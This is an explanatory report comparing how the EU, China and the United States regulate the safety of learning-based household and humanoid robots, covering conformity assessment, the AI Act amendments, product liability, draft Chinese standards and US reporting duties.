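In the European Union, a maker must show that a robot meets legal safety requirements before selling it. The maker usually does the checking itself, but an independent body must check the system when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. China has begun to plan mandatory safety standards for humanoids but has none in force. The United States does not approve household robots before sale and relies mainly on employers' duties, recalls and lawsuits.

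### When an outside body has to check the robot

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. Most makers will still assess their own machines. They analyse the risks, collect the evidence in a technical file, sign a declaration that the machine meets the requirements and attach the CE mark.

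The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories for which an independent body must carry out the conformity assessment. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two cover "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for safety components and the other for systems built into machines. For a built-in system, the body has to assess only that system.

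The assessment procedure therefore depends on what the machine learning does. If a trained network in the table-clearing robot detects people and triggers the protective stop, the maker may need an outside assessor for that network. If a laser scanner triggers the stop and the learned policy only decides how to pick up plates, the maker can probably assess the whole robot without one.

This creates an odd incentive not to offer learned safeguards. Suppose one maker trains its policy to leave knives on the table and presents this as a safeguard. The network then arguably performs a safety function, which could mean an outside assessor has to check it. A second maker that offers no such safeguard avoids the assessor. It would still break the law if it ignored a serious risk, because the safety requirements apply to every machine, but nobody outside the company would have to check the machine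 before sale.

Annex III of the Regulation adds requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. A separate computer can enforce a movement space quite easily, but a defined task is harder to enforce, because a robot clearing a table could take a plate from a child or give her a knife.

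### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

The Regulation does not appear to define "self-evolving", and the term allows two readings. On the narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep changing while people use them. This excludes a network that the maker froze before sale, because it will respond to the same image in the same way next year. On the broad reading, the term also covers frozen networks, because their behaviour developed through training rather than from a programmer's rules.

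The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words, but the broad one better serves the purpose of the check, since a frozen network is as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. No guidance from the European Commission seems to have settled the matter.

The answer affects most of these robots, because makers generally freeze a policy between releases. Retraining the policy every month on customers' data complicates the question, because the robot's behaviour then evolves, but only when the maker sends an update. A maker whose protective stop uses a trained network would be wise to consult an assessment body early, because discovering at the end that it needed one could delay the sale by months.

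### Why machinery left most of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. This includes AI that is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, but only if the product needs an assessment by an independent body. If frozen networks fall outside the Machinery Regulation's list, they will therefore usually not be high-risk under the AI Act either.

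The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. The Act's technical requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products. Most of the Act does not apply to Section B products, and the law for that type of product has to contain the requirements instead.

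The Commission now has to write these requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislators have empowered it to adopt. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

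The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplicate work. A vision system that detects people near a machine could have fallen under both laws. EUROGIP explains that a maker should no longer need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus refers to the "specific nature" of machinery and the need for simpler rules.

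Nobody knows yet how much protection the delegated acts will provide. EUROGIP says the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports that the amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, so a disagreement could cause delay.

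The Machinery Regulation starts to apply more than 18 months before the deadline for the delegated acts. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in other products to 2 August 2028, so the move to Section B is not the main cause of this gap. A machine that goes on sale in the meantime must still meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements.

During this period, makers may also use standards written for the AI Act. If they comply with the relevant ones, authorities will presume that their high-risk AI meets the Machinery Regulation's requirements. This helps only once the standards exist. The European Parliament and Council give the slow preparation of standards as one reason for changing the AI Act.

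The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. AI counts as one if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or automation normally doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception would apply to the table-clearing robot's policy even if its maker described it as a convenience feature, because a policy that swings a carving knife past a child clearly endangers her if it fails.

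However, the policy would probably still not be high-risk under the AI Act. It could endanger people, which makes it a safety component, but high-risk status here also depends on whether the Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment. The Regulation requires one only for machine learning that ensures a safety function.

Makers may get more opportunities to test robots in homes before sale, because the Omnibus lets member states allow real-world trials of high-risk AI in machinery. The maker must first agree a testing plan with an authority. If the plan required makers to report close passes and refused commands as well as injuries, the trials could provide much of the evidence that laboratory tests lack.

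### Who is responsible after an update?

The Machinery Regulation deals with later changes through the concept of substantial modification. A physical or digital change is substantial if it meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- Making the machine safe again requires new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

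A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for whatever the change affects, but a private owner who modifies a machine for personal use does not.

A monthly update planned by the maker would normally fall outside this definition, but the maker's risk assessment before the sale must still cover hazards from intended changes in the robot's behaviour, as far as the maker can foresee them. The maker can hardly foresee exactly how a policy will behave after six more rounds of training, so the technical retesting described earlier would have to fill that gap.

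The definition also fits mechanical changes better than learned ones. Suppose a care-home operator retrains the table-clearing robot to help residents out of their chairs. The robot would need a more stable base, so the operator would probably become its legal manufacturer. Retraining the robot to hand out cutlery may create an equally serious hazard. But the operator might fix that hazard with more training instead of a new guard, so the change might not count as substantial.

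The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers compensation when someone gets hurt. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and member states have to write it into national law. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to show that the maker was careless.

Several changes from the old directive of 1985 matter for trained robots:

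- Software counts as a product, including AI that a company supplies separately from the robot.
- Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that appears later if the cause was within its control, such as a bad update or a missing update that safety required.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence if the injured person presents a plausible case. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

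The power to order disclosure could be the most useful to a family. The family of the girl injured in Xiangyang asked for the robot's operating logs but did not get them. In a similar case against a maker in the EU, a judge could order the maker to disclose the logs. They would help most if they recorded which version of the policy was running and what the robot had detected, as well as whether the motors were working.

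Liability also gives makers a reason to prevent hazards that no standard covers. But it is a weak safeguard against rare injuries, because a small company may go bankrupt before it has to pay, and compensation comes only after someone has been hurt.

### China plans many standards but few binding rules

China's "Humanoid Robot and Embodied Intelligence Standard System" is a framework for organising future standards, so a robot cannot pass or fail it. Officials presented it in Beijing on 28 February 2026, according to Robotics & Automation News' *China creates first national standards for humanoid robots to support industry scale-up* (2026). Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* lists its six parts: common foundations, brain-like computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics.

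In August, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) says they would cover testing, technology, uses, safety governance and the assessment of social impact, with a common way to grade what robots can do. The total includes standards on subjects such as terminology and interfaces, which do little to protect a child.

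The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and one describes a platform for testing robots in simulation. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the number of one of the six, which begins with "GB/T", the prefix for voluntary standards.

Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters, gives some of the requirements:

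| Subject | Requirement or recommendation |
|---|---|
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s, recommended |
| Updating the robot's measurements of its own body | At least 200 times a second |
| Picking up a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% success |
| Picking up a soft or fragile object with one arm | At least 85% success |
| Extracting and combining information for decisions | At least 95% accuracy |

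Most of these figures measure ability rather than safety. A robot could fail to grasp 15 of every 100 wine glasses and still meet the requirement for fragile objects. The speed figure does relate directly to safety, but it may be too high for a heavy robot. The average humanoid in the IEEE study group's database weighs 66 kg. If we count half of that as moving mass, the contact formula from ISO/TS 15066 allows a brief bump to an adult's chest at up to about 0.42 m/s, and a lower speed for a child's face.

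China is also introducing identity codes for robots. According to IT之家 (2026), the ministry published draft rules on 6 November that would give every robot leaving a factory a unique code. The code would contain a manufacturer number, a product description, a serial number and other information. The rules would cover industrial, service and humanoid robots. An earlier platform, which tracks humanoids from factory to scrapyard, had already given codes to more than 28,000 robots by May.

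The coding standard is voluntary, but IT之家 says companies would in effect have to follow it once a government rule refers to it. The codes could help investigators identify a robot after an accident and help officials count the robots in use. They would not by themselves show what caused an injury, because robots of the same model may run different policies, and a robot's policy may change every month.

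Mandatory requirements are at a much earlier stage. The industry ministry's notice *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (MIIT, 2026) invited public comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start nine projects for mandatory humanoid standards. The requirements themselves are not finished, so robot makers have nothing to comply with yet.

Xinhua names three of the nine subjects: electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. Drafters would have 18 months for each standard, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), which relays the Russian agency RIA Novosti. If work began in January 2027, drafts would be due around July 2028, weeks before the EU's deadline for its delegated acts.

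The proposal on ethics is the most detailed so far. Global Times reports that robots would have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are on and could not encourage users to depend on them emotionally. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance. This could matter for care robots, since washing someone involves such contact, but a person with dementia may be unable to give meaningful confirmation. The standard would also require makers to protect private data and erase it when they scrap a robot.

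These rules address real concerns, but they would do little to stop a robot arm from hitting someone. The mechanical standard will probably matter more for that, but its content is still unknown.

The science ministry issued separate ethical guidelines for robot research on 30 November. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) lists safety, controllability and human oversight among their principles. A principle of human oversight doesn't specify how many robots one person may supervise or how quickly that person must respond, so two companies could apply it differently.

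### What existing American law requires

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance apply. An inspector could also use an industry standard as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard.

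These duties protect workers but not families. If a cleaning company sends a technician and a humanoid robot to a house, the company must protect the technician from the robot, but a child who lives there has to rely on consumer-product and injury law.

Household robots are consumer products, so they fall under the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The CPSC generally doesn't approve products before sale. A maker must notify the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The CPSC can then seek a recall. If the fault is in the robot's policy, the remedy might be a software update or an order to stop using the robot.

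The reporting duty depends on what the maker knows. If the robot's logs don't record a close pass with a knife, the maker may not learn of the hazard until someone gets cut. Good monitoring would give the maker more to report, so a company that prefers not to know might record less. A clear rule on which events a robot must log would remove that temptation.

State courts decide most injury claims. In many states, an injured person can win by showing that the product had a defective design or lacked an adequate warning, even if the maker was careful. Lawyers would probably argue about whether a safer design was practical. For instance, a maker might have to explain why it rejected refusal training, a method that had worked in published tests.

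The federal government seems to have no safety rule in force specifically for humanoids near people, and no mandatory standard for household robots in general. Retailers and insurers may still demand a UL or ISO certificate.

### The same robot in three markets

Suppose the maker wants to sell the table-clearing robot in all three markets in February 2027. A laser scanner triggers the robot's protective stop. The maker releases updates every month and freezes the policy between them.

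In the EU, the maker first has to check that the robot counts as machinery. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, and a table-clearing robot could arguably be a household appliance. The rest of this comparison assumes that it is machinery. In China, the robot may not count as a humanoid because it has wheels and only one arm, so the nine proposed standards might not cover it even after they take effect.

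| Question | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks it before sale? | The maker, because the policy performs no safety function | The maker, under general product-quality law | The maker, with no federal approval |
| What would change if a trained network triggered the stop? | An independent body might have to assess the network | No humanoid-specific mandatory rule yet | No automatic change in federal procedure |
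| What happens with a monthly update? | The maker should have covered planned changes in its risk assessment | The proposed identity code may stay the same | The duty to report hazards continues |
| What can an injured family do? | Claim compensation and ask a court to order disclosure | Claim compensation for a defective product | Sue in a state court and request evidence |

Suppose the third monthly update makes the robot give a child a knife, and she cuts her hand. The laser scanner, brakes and speed limit all worked. In the EU, the family could argue that the update made the robot defective, and the maker could not escape liability just because the fault appeared after the sale. In the United States, the maker might have to report the defect within a day and stop the robots from handling cutlery. In China, the family could also claim compensation. Investigators could use the identity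 code to identify the robot, but they would need the maker's records to find out which policy it was running at the time.
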